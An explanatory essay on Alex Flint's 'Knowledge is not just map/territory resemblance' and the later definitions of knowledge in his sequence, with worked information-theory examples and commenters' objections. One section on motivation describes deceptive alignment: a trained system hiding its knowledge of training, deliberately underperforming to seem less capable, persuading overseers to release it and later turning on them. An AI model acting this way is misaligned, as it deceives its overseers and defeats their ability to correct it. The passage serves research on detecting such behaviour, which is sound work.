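# Alex Flint's "Knowledge is not just map/territory resemblance"

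## What it means to look for knowledge in a physical system

"Knowledge is not just map/territory resemblance" is a short 2021 essay by Alex Flint about how anyone could recognize knowledge in a physical object. Flint is an independent researcher in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems use their abilities for good. He wrote an earlier essay, *The ground of optimization*, with support from OAK, a monastic community in the Berkeley hills.

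In "Knowledge is not just map/territory resemblance", Alex Flint tests the idea that a region of the world holds knowledge when it comes to look like the rest of the world. He rejects it because a map in a computer's memory need not look like what it maps. The essay is the second of six in his sequence *The accumulation of knowledge*, which he published in 2021 on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, and on the AI Alignment Forum. The three definitions he tries later in the sequence do not satisfy him either.

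The title borrows a metaphor from Alfred Korzybski, an early twentieth-century Polish philosopher. According to Batista's *The Map Is Not the Territory* (2016), people remember Korzybski for a single line, that a map is not the territory it represents. They usually quote it as a warning against confusing beliefs with things. But in *Science and Sanity* (1933), Korzybski added that a correct map is useful because its structure is similar to the territory's. Flint tests a theory close to this.

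The map/territory metaphor is widely used on LessWrong. Posts under the site's *map and territory* tag include several by its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, from 2007 onwards. In LessWrong's explanation, the map is a person's mental model, the territory is whatever is really there, and people who bring the two closer together make better choices and meet fewer surprises. *The Map-Territory Distinction Creates Confusion* criticizes the model but grants that it is "pretty core to the LessWrong worldview". It objects that the model implies a correspondence theory of truth, on which a belief is true when it matches the facts, and so brings in unnecessary metaphysical assumptions.

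Flint takes the map/territory metaphor literally. A map is a physical object, so it is part of the territory. He treats the territory as the whole physical system under study, and the map as a region within it that supposedly holds knowledge of the rest. The configuration of each is its complete physical state at one moment. He looks for a correspondence (any systematic relation) between the two configurations that would amount to knowledge. The most familiar candidate is resemblance, a match between the parts of the map and the parts of the territory.

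### The question

Flint imagines a sealed shipping container with animals, plants and computers moving about inside. Someone claims that knowledge is accumulating in one corner, and Flint asks what this means at the level of physics. Because the container is sealed, the answer can't rely on someone outside to explain what any marks in the corner stand for.

Flint asks the same question about Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on or off at each step according to how many of their neighbors are on. An "on" cell stays on if two or three neighbors are on, and an "off" cell switches on if exactly three are. These rules are rich enough that people have built working computers out of cells. Suppose someone marks a patch of the grid and says that knowledge is building up in it. The person testing the claim knows the state of every cell and the rules, but does not know the encoding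 (how the supposed knowledge is physically stored), where an agent might end and its environment begin, or which mechanism does the computing.

The most abstract version removes even the grid, leaving a list of numbers, a rule that updates it step by step, and a claim that some of the numbers are gaining knowledge. Flint wants to say what would make that claim true.

### What would count as an answer

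Flint asks for necessary and sufficient conditions for knowledge. These must hold in every case of knowledge and only in cases of knowledge, so a definition fails if even one case lacks them or if an ordinary rock meets them. He also requires the definition to count anything that exerts goal-directed influence over the future as accumulating knowledge.

Flint also wants the conditions stated at the level of physics, for a given region of space, without assuming anything about how the matter inside or outside that region is organized. A definition therefore cannot take "agent" and "computer" as basic terms, though it may first construct them from physical ones, and humans, robots and computers can still serve as examples. Before saying that the corner of the container holds knowledge because a computer there has saved a file, or because an animal has learned where the food is, one must explain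 in physical terms what a file or a learner is.

Flint sets aside practical means of detecting or limiting knowledge. This makes the task easier in one respect, because a definition that nobody could apply without re-running the whole container thousands of times would still be acceptable unless someone found a counterexample.

Some readers doubted that the task makes sense. Chris Leong, commenting on Flint's opening post, argued that a collection of particles represents something only within an interpretative frame, and that the importance of a fact depends on the goal. Flint agreed that knowledge exists with respect to a goal, but asked whether there is really no objective difference between a rock from outer space and an alien artifact that carries deep facts about the universe in a form any intelligent species could decode. The example is good evidence that there is something to define,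 but weaker evidence that it can be defined without reference to a reader, because "any intelligent species could decode it" is a statement about readers.

### Why an alignment researcher wants one

Flint began this inquiry because he worries about power and wants to recognize entities that could greatly influence the future. His working hypothesis is that an entity needs knowledge of its environment before it can have power over it. His main example is humans, who learn how their surroundings work, act on what they learn, and pass it on as culture. He also includes natural selection, which over many generations records features of the environment in the genome. He presents these examples as illustrations of the hypothesis, not as proof.

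The hypothesis matters in practice because of machine learning. Developers use a large automated search to find a policy, the rule by which a trained system turns inputs into actions, and they understand little of how the policy works inside. They may therefore release a system with more influence than they expect. Flint's example is a robot vacuum cleaner that unexpectedly accumulates knowledge about the people in its household. With a sound theory of knowledge, developers might discover this before the machine leaves the factory, or notice it later and switch the machine off. They might also limit a machine's power by limiting what it can come to know.

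In an exchange under the post, Flint clarified that a vacuum cleaner that had only recorded videos of its owners would trouble him less than one that had worked out their psychology, even though the videos might contain all the data needed to do so. He was looking for information that is also ready for use in action. This distinction causes problems for several of the later definitions.

A machine may hide what it knows when questioned, so Flint wanted a definition of knowledge that would let him look directly at its internals, though he admitted that this might be impossible. His concern is deceptive alignment, a term he takes from Evan Hubinger and colleagues for a system that comes to understand its own training and then produces whatever outputs will persuade its overseers to release it. Such a system must first acquire knowledge of the training process, which the overseers would like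 to detect and the system has strong reason to hide. A commenter proposed looking at the bets a system is willing to make. Flint thought this a good measure where it is available, but pointed out that a deceptive system might accept losses at first to seem less intelligent, and turn on its overseers later.

Flint had another reason, which does not depend on current training methods. A ball rolling down a hill, a computer finding the square root of two by repeatedly improving an estimate, and a team of people building a house all reach their end state despite disturbances. According to Flint, only the builders accumulate knowledge as they go. If he is right, knowledge may be what distinguishes agents from other processes that reach a target state, and researchers could study agency without first separating agent from environment. The computer is a debatable case because its memory holds a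 better approximation of the root at every step, though the root is not really part of its surroundings.

### The philosophers' question

Philosophers have long debated the definition of knowledge, but from a different starting point. Traditionally, they defined it as justified true belief: a person knows something if it is true, they believe it, and they are justified in believing it. In 1963 Edmund Gettier published counterexamples to this definition. In a similar case, someone reads the time from a stopped clock at a moment when it happens to be right. Their belief is reasonable and true, but true only by luck. Philosophers responded by adding conditions. Some required that the belief rest on no false premise, others that it come from a reliable process or have a causal connection to the fact, but each proposal met new counterexamples.

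A contributor to the economics site Econlib does not find this alarming, and defends justified true belief as a fair approximation of what people mean by "knowledge". On this view the approximation is never exact, because saying that someone knows something also implies that they are not in a Gettier case.

Flint surveyed this debate in the last post of the sequence and found it "extremely disappointing". He complained that philosophers focus on the meaning of the words "know" and "believe" and spend much of their effort charting one another's positions. His main objection was that they all begin with a subject who has beliefs. In the shipping container example, part of the task is to find out whether there is such a subject, and where it is. It seemed to him that nobody had considered starting from physics, though he did not think this approach was better in every way.

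That last charge is too strong. Flint says he relied mainly on one article, in the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, and he invited better-read people to correct him. Fred Dretske, in *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), had based an account of knowledge on the mathematical theory of communication, though he too ended up treating knowledge as a kind of belief. Flint also conceded to a reader of the essay on resemblance that "knowledge" may be the wrong word, since what he describes is not quite what philosophers or cognitive scientists mean by it. The concession weakens his criticism of the philosophers, who were mostly answering another question, but it does not undermine his own question.

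Flint argues that probability theory, though it looks like a more promising place to start, is a guide to building a reasoner and not a way to recognize knowledge in an existing system. The theory specifies exactly how a reasoner should hold beliefs and revise them on new evidence. To apply it to finished neural networks, an engineer would have to take each one apart and check whether anything inside approximates that procedure. Flint compares the theory to the assembly manual for one desktop computer, which would be a poor definition of computation.

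### Measuring a correspondence in bits

Flint took one idea from Yudkowsky, who argued in "Engines of Cognition" that, under the laws of thermodynamics, no one can gain knowledge of a thing without physical evidence from it. If so, a map must at least carry information about its territory, and mathematicians know how to measure information.

The basic measure is entropy, the amount of uncertainty about which state a thing is in. If a thing X is in state x with probability p(x), its entropy in bits is

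H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

where the sum runs over all possible states. Roughly, this is the average number of yes-or-no questions that a good questioner needs to identify the state. The mutual information between X and a second thing, Y, is the entropy of each taken separately, added up, minus the entropy of the pair taken together:

I(X;Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y).

It is the number of bits of uncertainty about one thing that a person loses, on average, by learning the state of the other.

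Suppose a crate is equally likely to be in any of eight places in the container. Finding it takes three yes-or-no questions, so its position has 3 bits of entropy. A slip of paper correctly records which half of the container the crate is in, so the slip has 1 bit of entropy. Because the crate's position determines what is written on the slip, the two together still have only 3 bits. Their mutual information is 3 + 1 − 3 = 1 bit, and someone who reads the slip needs one fewer question to find the crate. If someone had filled in the slip by tossing a coin, the two together would have 4 bits of entropy and their mutual information would be zero.

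Every quantity in this calculation depends on probabilities. A single crate and a single slip have no mutual information until somebody specifies where else the crate could have been and what else the slip could have shown. An investigator can get the probabilities by setting up the container many times, with the crate in different places, and recording what the slip shows each time. Alternatively, the investigator can use a single configuration and treat its many parts as the sample, which is how Flint gives "resemblance" a definite meaning.

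## Resemblance as a definition, and the map stored in a computer

Flint's first definition is that knowledge accumulates in a region as the region comes to resemble the whole system more closely. This sounds right in the shipping container example. If an investigator found a sheet of paper in the corner with marks arranged like the objects around it, she would naturally say that the corner holds knowledge of the container. If the marks matched the objects' arrangement better each time she returned, she would say that knowledge was accumulating there.

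Flint gives two more cases. On a sailing ship from a few hundred years ago, drawings of the nearby coastline would be good evidence that some process on board was gathering knowledge. In a military planning room, an investigator could find out whether figurines on a table record anything by comparing their positions with the coordinates of cities, people or buildings outside.

To make "resemblance" precise, Flint converts a picture of a map and a picture of its territory to grayscale. He pairs each pixel of the first with a pixel of the second and uses a two-way histogram to count how often each map shade occurs with each territory shade. If the shade of a pixel in one picture helps to predict the shade of its partner in the other, the pictures have mutual information, and the more they have, the more the map resembles the territory. The same method would work with measurements of how much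 light the Earth's surface reflects, or with the on and off cells of the Game of Life.

Someone must first pair the pixels, and the histogram then ignores where each pixel lies. The score depends on that pairing, and the main objection to Flint's counterexample is about who may choose it.

### A map with sixteen cells

For example, the territory could be a four-by-four grid with land in the two western columns and sea in the two eastern ones, and the map could be another four-by-four grid whose cells are dark or light. The investigator pairs each map cell with the territory cell in the same position and counts how often each combination of shade and terrain occurs.

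| Map | Dark on land | Dark on sea | Light on land | Light on sea | Score (bits per cell) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank sheet | 0 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Half-drawn chart | 4 | 0 | 4 | 8 | 0.31 |
| Faithful copy | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 1 |
| Color-reversed copy | 0 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| Copy altered by a key | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

In the faithful copy, half the cells are dark, so the shade of a cell has 1 bit of entropy. Half the territory is land, so the terrain also has 1 bit. Only two combinations of shade and terrain occur, equally often, so the pair has 1 bit too, and the score is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit per cell. If a cartographer starts with a blank sheet and darkens the land cells one by one, the score rises from 0 to 0.31 when half of them are dark and to 1 when all of them are, as the definition requires.

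The color-reversed copy also scores 1, because anyone who knows the shade of a cell still knows the terrain. Flint's measure is therefore broader than the everyday idea of looking alike. It includes any relation between shade and terrain that is the same all over the map.

Suppose a computer flips every cell in the first and third columns of the map before storing it. This rule, the key, changes four land cells and four sea cells and leaves the dark cells in the two middle columns, half over land and half over sea. All four combinations of dark or light with land or sea occur equally often, so the pair has 2 bits of entropy and the score is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0. Yet anyone with the key can flip the same two columns again and recover the coastline exactly.

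Any key that reverses eight of the sixteen cells gives a score of zero for every territory with eight land cells. If the key reverses k land cells, it must also reverse 8 − k sea cells. That leaves 8 − k land cells dark and turns 8 − k sea cells dark, so as many dark cells lie over land as over sea. The computer stores each of the 12,870 territories with eight land cells as a different grid, but the histogram gives all of these grids the same score as a blank sheet.

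### The computer file

Flint's own counterexample is less detailed. A paper map is easy to recognize, he writes, because its marks have the same spatial layout as the things they stand for. If the map is a file on a digital computer, there should still be some relation between the state of the memory and the shape of the coast, but nobody would expect to find it so easily. Written out in steps, the argument is:

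1. A computer inside the territory can hold an accurate map as a file. While the file becomes more accurate, knowledge accumulates in the region that the computer's memory occupies.
2. The encoding determines which physical state stores which map, and some encodings leave no match between the parts of the memory and the parts of the territory.
3. A measure of resemblance compares the parts of a single configuration as they stand, without being told the encoding.
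4. Knowledge can therefore accumulate in a region that does not come to resemble the territory.

This shows that resemblance is not necessary for knowledge. Flint concludes that no notion of resemblance defined on a single configuration can provide both necessary and sufficient conditions for knowledge. If the steps hold, the computer file is enough to establish this, since a condition that isn't necessary can't be both.

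A defender of resemblance has to treat a map on paper and a map in computer memory alike. If they reject the first step because a file is not knowledge until something reads it, then the paper plan and the ship's charts are not knowledge until someone looks at them, and the definition no longer covers the cases that made it attractive.

The sixteen cells help with the second step by supplying an encoding for which the histogram fails completely. But Flint makes a claim about every notion of resemblance, and one grid cannot prove that. A more general argument is that if a measure gives low scores to many combinations of map and territory, an engineer can choose an encoding that stores each territory as a grid with a low score for that territory, provided there are enough such grids for every territory to have its own. This works against every measure except those that give high scores to almost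 everything.

In the literature review that closes his sequence, Flint writes that the counterexamples to his first three definitions seem to show that none of them is sufficient. But the computer file is a case of knowledge without resemblance, so it shows that resemblance is not necessary for knowledge. A counterexample to sufficiency would be a case of resemblance without knowledge. Rohin Shah, who summarized the sequence for the *Alignment Newsletter*, correctly wrote that the definition fails to cover cases of knowledge in which the map does not look like the territory. Flint told him that the summary looked good.

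The slip does not undermine the essay's conclusion, but it hides the question of whether resemblance, where an investigator finds it, guarantees that knowledge is present. Flint never answers that question.

### Resemblance without knowledge

Hilary Putnam, an American philosopher, opened *Reason, Truth and History* (1981) with an ant crawling across a patch of sand. By chance, its trail looks like a caricature of Winston Churchill. Putnam thought that most people, on reflection, would deny that the ant had drawn Churchill, since it had never seen him and did not intend to depict anyone. He added that the printed name "Winston Churchill" represents Churchill without looking like him. The name is much like Flint's computer file, but Flint did not include a case like the ant's trail, which resembles something without representing it.

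The ant could crawl over spilled sand in the shipping container and happen to leave a trail that matches the arrangement of the crates. The resemblance score would rise as it crawled, so by the resemblance definition knowledge would be accumulating in the sand. But the crates had no influence on the ant's path, and the trail would have been the same if they had stood elsewhere. Such a coincidence is very unlikely on a large floor, but a sufficient condition for knowledge must hold in unlikely cases too.

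Chloe Thompson, who commented on the opening post of Flint's sequence, would accept this result. She was content to say that if someone draws a dot on a map at random and it happens to match an object's position, the map contains knowledge of that position, because an investigator could then judge an inscribed rock from outer space without knowing how the inscription got there. That is an advantage for anyone who has only one configuration to look at. Flint can't easily accept the result, though, because he agrees with Yudkowsky that nothing gains knowledge of a thing without physical evidence from it, and the ant has no evidence about the crates.

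The American philosopher Nelson Goodman had arguments that do not rely on chance. In *Languages of Art* (1968), he pointed out that resemblance, unlike representation, is symmetric. A portrait of the Duke of Wellington resembles the Duke as much as the Duke resembles the portrait, but the Duke does not represent the portrait. An object also resembles itself perfectly but rarely represents itself.

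In *Sept restrictions regardant la ressemblance* (2020), the French translation of his 1972 essay "Seven Strictures on Similarity", Goodman adds that a coin is not a picture of another coin, nor a girl a picture of her twin sister. Even a symbol that refers to something and closely resembles it may fail to be a picture of it. He imagines a page that begins and ends with the phrase "the last seven words of this page". The first occurrence refers to the second and looks just like it, but nobody would call it a picture. In Goodman's view, something is a picture because it stands for its subject within a system of symbols. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Goodman's Aesthetics* (2005) quotes his summary that "denotation is the core of representation".

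Flint's measure is also symmetric, because the mutual information between X and Y equals that between Y and X. As the ship's cartographer completes a chart, the cliffs come to resemble the chart as much as the chart resembles the cliffs. The definition therefore counts the cliffs as accumulating knowledge, even though they have not changed and Flint wanted to exclude ordinary rocks.

Putnam and Goodman were writing about representation, not knowledge. Their cases also apply to knowledge if a map must be about its territory to hold knowledge of it, and the cliffs seem to be a failure on any view. According to *What is Physics For?* (2026), philosophers of science now widely accept that visual resemblance is neither necessary nor sufficient for scientific representation. An artist's impression of a newly discovered planet may look very like the planet even if no scientist uses it to represent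 the planet. But the same paper lists several current theories that explain representation by similarity or shared structure, so the failure of visual resemblance does not rule out every kind of resemblance.

### Whether the resemblance is only hidden

A defender of the definition can use this against Flint. He says that the relation between the memory and the coastline exists but is not easy to discover, and concludes that the encoding may make a map impossible to recognize from a single configuration. Both remarks are about finding the resemblance, and Flint said at the start that he was not asking for a practical method of detection. Perhaps the file does resemble the coast, and an investigator would see the resemblance if she compared the right parts.

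Whether this works depends on how the investigator pairs the cells. Suppose first that each map cell is paired in advance with the territory cell in the same position. The score for the stored grid is then exactly zero, and more patience or a better microscope would not change it, because the investigator has already counted every cell correctly.

Suppose instead that she may pair the cells however she likes. The stored grid has eight dark cells, and the territory has eight land cells. She can pair every dark cell with a land cell and every light cell with a sea cell in more than 1.6 billion ways, each of which gives a perfect score of 1. The grid now resembles the territory, but the resemblance is worthless because the same grid perfectly matches all 12,870 possible territories with eight land cells, so she can't use it to tell which one is real. Any other grid with eight dark cells matches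 them equally well, including one filled in at random.

Free pairing still misses some maps. Suppose the land lies in the first and third columns, and the computer uses the same key as before. The key turns every land cell light and leaves every sea cell light, so the stored grid is blank and scores zero under any pairing. Yet it is the correct file for that territory, and anyone with the key can turn it back into the right map.

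The problem with free pairing is old. In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), the philosopher Bertrand Russell argued that people know only the structure of the unperceived world, and nothing of its intrinsic qualities. The mathematician Max Newman replied in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928). He explains that two systems have the same structure if their members can be matched one to one so that members of the first are related exactly when their counterparts in the second are. His example is a group of people, some of whom know each other. If you draw a dot for each person and join the dots of those who are acquainted, the drawing has the same structure as the group, even though the dots don't look like people and being joined by a line is nothing like being acquainted.

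Newman's objection is that a claim about structure means very little unless it specifies a relation. For any structure, a collection with the right number of members has that structure under some relation. Saying that the world has a certain structure under some relation therefore tells us only how many things are in it. Free pairing weakens resemblance in the same way, because resemblance then depends only on whether the number of dark cells fits the number of land cells. Korzybski's claim that a good map shares the structure of its territory also needs to specify a relation, or it is true of far too many maps.

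Newman considered two ways of excluding the unwanted relations. The first is to admit only "real" relations and reject "fictitious" ones, which are just lists of the pairs they hold between. He answered with an example of four events called a, α, β and γ, and a list that pairs a with each of the others. The list looks fictitious, but the relation "denoted by letters of different alphabets" holds between exactly the same pairs and is more than a list. The second way is to admit only important relations. Newman replied that if we know only which things the relations connect, we have no standard for calling one more important than another.

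Goodman reached a comparable result about similarity in general. If any grouping of things counts as a shared property, then any two things have as many properties in common as any other two. In a world of three objects, each pair shares two properties: belonging to that pair and belonging to the group of all three. Counting only the important properties does not help much, because importance depends on who is comparing and why. At an airport check-in desk, a passer-by may notice a suitcase's shape and color, while the pilot cares about its weight and the owner about its destination. This remedy would be especially unsuitable for Flint, because he wants a definition that doesn't mention a reader with interests.

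Russell wrote to Newman about the objection on April 24, 1928, and philosophers have usually read the letter as a concession. Landini (2018) argues in *Well-Ordering in the Russell–Newman Controversy* that a "not" is missing from the letter, which would change our understanding of how Russell saw the challenge. The counting argument holds on either reading.

Flint's investigator can see the whole container and already knows many of the relations in it, whereas Russell was asking about events that nobody perceives. Newman thought Russell needed a relation known directly, such as being close together in space and time, and the investigator has that one. She could allow only pairings that keep neighboring cells next to each other. On a four-by-four grid there are just eight of these, the four rotations and their mirror images. In all eight, the dark band of the stored grid stays in the middle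 of the territory, running either north to south or east to west, and half of it still lies over land, so the score is always zero. This sensible restriction returns her to the first result, in which the file does not resemble the coast.

The investigator might also study the rest of the computer. The complete configuration includes the program that reads the file, and the laws of physics determine what that program will display. A definition of resemblance could involve simulating the physics forward from one configuration and checking whether a picture of the coast appears. Flint's conclusion covers "any notion of resemblance" defined on a single configuration. If that includes this procedure, he has not shown that the procedure fails. But the investigator would then be examining later configurations as well, and she would find no picture if nobody ever opened the file.

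She could find the key more directly by moving the coastline, letting the computer update its file, and noting which memory cells changed and how. That would also require more than one configuration, and it is close to the definition Flint tries next, which is based on mutual information across many runs of the whole system.

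## Four definitions proposed after resemblance

### Mutual information over many runs

Flint's second definition also uses mutual information, but it is calculated across many runs of the whole container instead of by pairing the cells of one map with those of one territory. By this definition, knowledge accumulates in a region if the region's mutual information with its surroundings rises.

This removes the problem of encodings. Suppose all 65,536 patterns of land and sea on the sixteen-cell grid are equally likely, and the computer uses the same key in every run. The territory then has 16 bits of entropy. The key turns each territory into a different stored grid, so the file also has 16 bits. The territory and file together still have only 16 bits, because each determines the other. The mutual information is therefore 16 + 16 − 16 = 16 bits, the highest possible, even though many of these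 files score zero when compared with their territories cell by cell.

Flint's example is a computer with a camera that searches the container for an object and saves the object's location. If the investigator puts the object somewhere different in each run, she will find that the computer's configuration comes to carry information about the object. She doesn't need to know how the computer stores the location, or even that it is a computer.

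But the light that reaches the camera also falls on the computer's case. Each photon may excite an electron or break a chemical bond, so over time the case acquires an imprint that depends on where the object is. The same happens to any rock that light from the object reaches. By this definition, the case and the rock may contain as much knowledge about the object's position as the computer does.

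Vikrant Varma, a research engineer at DeepMind, replied that background noise might remove the imprint. He compared the noise to a one-time pad, a random key that a sender uses only once. If the computer picked a new random key in every run and kept no copy, the stored grid and the territory together would have 32 bits of entropy, and their mutual information would be 16 + 16 − 32 = 0. Many things besides the object disturb the atoms of the case, and they act like a random key to an investigator who doesn't know about them. Varma granted that someone who did know about them would see knowledge accumulating in the imprint, as it does on photographic film.

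Ordinary noise, however, hides information less completely than a one-time pad. Suppose 1,000 spots on the case each register which half of the container the object is in, and random disturbances make each spot wrong four times in ten. One spot carries only about 0.03 bits. But if the errors are independent, about 600 spots will be right, so the majority will almost always be right, and together the spots carry nearly the full 1 bit. A computer case has far more than 1,000 atoms. The reply also depends on what the investigator varies between runs. If she moves the object and keeps everything else the same, there is no noise.

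Other readers suggested that knowledge should survive small disturbances. If someone shifted a few atoms in a moon rock, its detailed record of human history would change, but a ship with a few atoms shifted would still produce the same chart. This requirement excludes the computer case, whose imprint consists of tiny differences, but not a dusty floor on which a crate has left a clean rectangle. That trace would also survive small disturbances, yet few people would say that the floor knows where the crate stood.

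Flint's other counterexample is a computer that examines its own processor with an electron microscope and draws up a circuit diagram. The computer is clearly learning something, but the definition can't measure a region's knowledge of itself or of any whole that contains it. If a region R is part of a whole W, the state of W determines the state of R, so H(R,W) = H(W). These two terms cancel in the formula for mutual information, leaving I(R;W) = H(R). A region's information about the whole therefore always equals its own entropy, whether the region is a computer studying itself or a rock.

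The quantity can change over time, although Flint says it stays constant. A memory that is blank at the start of every run and holds a different location at the end of each gains entropy. The definition still fails, because entropy measures only how much the region varies between runs. A tray of sixteen coins, tossed again for each run, has 16 bits of information about the container it sits in, as much as the finished map. One reader pointed out that part of the computer could still learn about the rest, and this does solve the problem in Flint's example. If the investigator compares the memory with the processor, and uses processors with different circuits, the information rises as the diagram improves.

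The alignment researcher Abram Demski proposed keeping the simple definition, that an object knows about something whenever the two have mutual information, and building more demanding kinds of knowledge on top of it. One of these is know-how, the ability to take part successfully in some pattern, which even a screw has when it fits a threaded hole. An object learns, relative to a goal, if experience increases the range of situations in which it meets that goal. Information is accessible if gaining it helps the object meet the goal. If an event rearranges a few cells in a sleeping person who never notices, the person has information about the event, but it isn't accessible.

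Flint liked the simplicity of this but answered that it would now require a definition of a goal. Demski's proposal accounts for the rock by calling what it has the lowest grade of knowledge. The proposal still has to define the grade that worries Flint, the kind that gives a machine power, and it relies on the term "accessible" to do so.

### Information in a digital abstraction layer

Flint next tried to explain accessibility in physical terms. The electrons in a computer's memory cell can be arranged in a huge number of ways, but engineers group these arrangements into two states, "high" and "low". Anyone who knows which cells are high and which are low can work out the computer's next instruction, and so its next pattern of highs and lows, without knowing where any electron is. Flint calls such a grouping a digital abstraction layer. Any two detailed states in the same group must be followed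 by states that also share a group.

Most groupings fail this test. One that passes comes from a pattern people have built in the Game of Life that runs a second, larger Game of Life, in which each large cell consists of many thousands of small ones. The large cells follow the usual rules, so their present state predicts their next one. Grouping the boards by whether each row has an odd or even number of "on" cells fails, because you can't predict the next step's result from knowing this for every row now.

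The new definition equates a region's knowledge with the mutual information between its coarse states, such as highs and lows, and the detailed configuration of the whole system. This covers computer memory and the genome, where the atoms at each position form one of four bases and so store 2 bits. Flint argues that it excludes the marks stray photons leave on a computer's case, because they don't belong to a layer of such coarse states.

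To serve this purpose, the definition must allow the camera's readings as inputs. If the computer's coarse states alone determined the next ones, nothing from the camera could affect them, and the computer could never learn where an object is. The clean rectangle on the dusty floor also satisfies the definition, because a stable mark's next state can be predicted perfectly from its current one.

The definition also doesn't deal with self-knowledge, although Flint thought it did. The detailed state of a computer determines its coarse state, so the information the coarse state carries about the whole is again just the coarse state's own entropy. A computer that fills its memory with random digits would score as well as one that stores a diagram of its processor.

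Flint rejected the definition for a different reason. He imagined a computer that saves every image from its camera and does nothing else. It has at least as much information about its surroundings as a computer that uses the same images to build a model and then deletes them. If D is the stored data, M a model computed from D alone, and T the territory, then

I(M;T) ≤ I(D;T).

No calculation can add information about the territory that the data lacked. A model usually contains less than the data, because building it discards detail. By this definition, a machine that replaces its recordings with a model of what they show can't gain knowledge and will usually lose some, at the point when most people would say it had begun to understand.

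After the example of the computer case, Flint concluded that accumulating information is necessary but not sufficient for a region to accumulate knowledge. The data recorder also undermines the claim that it is necessary, because a computer that works on old recordings accumulates knowledge without taking in new information. The computer still needs to have information, so the weaker claim that knowledge requires information could still be true.

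Defenders of mutual information can reply that the recorder does know more, and that the model-builder has only put its knowledge into a more usable form. This reply is consistent, and it may be the best description of a library that nobody has read. But the quantity they call knowledge then doesn't indicate the danger Flint wanted to detect, unless they add some limit on decoding effort.

### Sensitivity of action

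Flint next defines knowledge by what a system does. In his example, a computer scans the sky for a satellite and has enough power to send it only one message. At first, the computer has roughly the same chance of success wherever the satellite is. As it gathers noisy observations, it settles on an estimate of the satellite's position. Its chance of success then rises if the satellite is there and falls if it is anywhere else. Knowledge here commits the computer to one version of the world, though it is usually thought to make an agent more flexible.

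To measure this commitment, Flint devised a test with go-karts. A computer-driven kart detects a right turn with its camera and plans for it. As the kart enters the turn, the tester freezes the world and replaces the track with one that turns left. The kart has already begun to steer right, so it takes the left turn worse than if it had approached that turn normally. A simpler kart drives straight until it hits a wall, corrects its course a little and drives on. It does equally badly with or without the swap, because it never planned for the right turn.

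In general, the tester moves a system from one environment to another and compares its performance there with how it would have performed if it had started there. The average shortfall over many similar environments measures how much the system had learned about the first one. The test handles the data recorder well. The simple kart with a hard drive that saves everything its sensors detect has more information than the kart that plans, but it scores zero because it drives the same way after the swap.

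The result depends on when the tester swaps the track, though. Halfway round a right turn, collisions have already pointed the simple kart to the right. If the tester swaps in a left turn at that moment, the kart will do worse than if it had approached the left turn normally, and it will get credit for knowledge because of the direction it is facing. The test also needs a standard of performance, so somebody must first say what the system is trying to do, which Flint had hoped to avoid.

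Flint's own counterexample is the sailing ship whose crew draws the coast. Suppose their chart is accurate, but the ship sinks before anyone uses it. No action depended on the chart, so by this test there was no knowledge on board. Yet anyone who had visited the ship would have seen knowledge accumulating on the chart table, so knowledge does not have to influence actual behavior.

One way to save the definition is to ask what the crew would have done with the chart if the ship had survived. When a reader of Rohin Shah's newsletter suggested this, Shah suspected Flint would object that nobody has defined "would have" for an investigator who starts with only a closed physical system and a region inside it. That objection would be awkward for Flint, because his own go-kart test relies on what would have happened on another track.

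Charlie Steiner addressed the ship example in a comment on Flint's essay. He argued that we call a map knowledge before we have seen anyone use it because we expect someone to be able to read it. An investigator could try to predict whether a chart is legible from the positions of its atoms, but she would run into strange cases unless she also modeled the surroundings in terms of beliefs and purposes, to see who might read it. This explains the chart better than the go-kart test does, but it means giving up Flint's hope of finding knowledge in a region without first identifying the agents around it.

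John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, suggested a model from economics that explicitly includes the reader's role. In this model, an agent chooses an action for every way the world could be, but must choose the same action for any two worlds it can't tell apart. For example, a medieval smith who can't distinguish two kinds of iron has to work both in the same way. A note whose symbols depend on the iron's composition would let him treat them differently. On this model, the note is valuable because it gives him more choices, and the sunken chart would have given more choices to any sailor who could read it.

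### What a map is for

The remaining definition comes from Demski's *Teleosemantics!* (2023), published two years after Flint's sequence. It is about meaning more than knowledge. Demski argues that a symbol means whatever some process has optimized it to reflect accurately. The idea comes from philosophy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, such theories explain what a mental state is about by its biological function, and usually take a thing's function to be what natural selection or a similar process selected it for.

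Demski thinks that correspondence alone can't explain meaning. If correspondence consists of information, it depends on somebody's probabilities. If a map is about whatever it fits best, accidental matches count, and thoroughly false beliefs are hard to explain. A blindfolded woman in Paris who thinks she is in London may have a detailed mental map of her surroundings that is wrong in every respect, but it is still a map of her surroundings because they are what she was trying to get right.

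Teleosemantics also explains why a chart is about the cliffs and not the reverse, which no symmetric measure can do. The cartographer keeps changing the chart, not the cliffs, until the two match. Sometimes people instead change the world to fit the symbol, as builders do with an architect's plan. When a reader raised commands and intentions, which also work this way, Demski agreed that a full theory should cover them.

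The theory handles several of the earlier cases. The sunken chart is about the coast because its makers drew it to fit the coast, whether or not anyone read it. The rock isn't about its surroundings, and the ant's trail isn't about the crates, because nothing adjusted either one to match. But the theory doesn't measure how much knowledge a map contains, since a careless chart and an excellent one may have the same subject. It also doesn't separate a data recorder from a machine that builds models, because an engineer may design both for accuracy. To define knowledge, teleosemantics would need at least a further condition about accuracy.

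Flint objected that the theory only moves the problem. To find out what the concept "thermodynamics" refers to, one might have to study the people who shaped it and the goals in their minds. The meanings of those goals depend in turn on earlier minds, and so on without end. Papineau's chapter *Teleosemantics* describes a similar regress. If mental states get their meaning from being interpreted by other mental states, the meaning of those other states also needs explaining. Philosophers usually respond by looking for original meaning, which a state has in its own right.

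Ramana Kumar, an alignment researcher, replied to Flint that some optimization needs no mind. Natural selection shaped animals' eyes and brains without any beliefs about what they were for, so the chain can end there. He admitted that for some questions the whole history of life, or even of the universe, might be relevant. In the *Dialogue on What It Means For Something to Have A Function/Purpose*, Kumar was less satisfied with this kind of answer. He said that evolution explains how a thing came to have a function, but he wanted to know what in the thing itself gives it that function. Wentworth added that evolution also produces stretches of DNA that do nothing, so having evolved can't be enough to give something a function.

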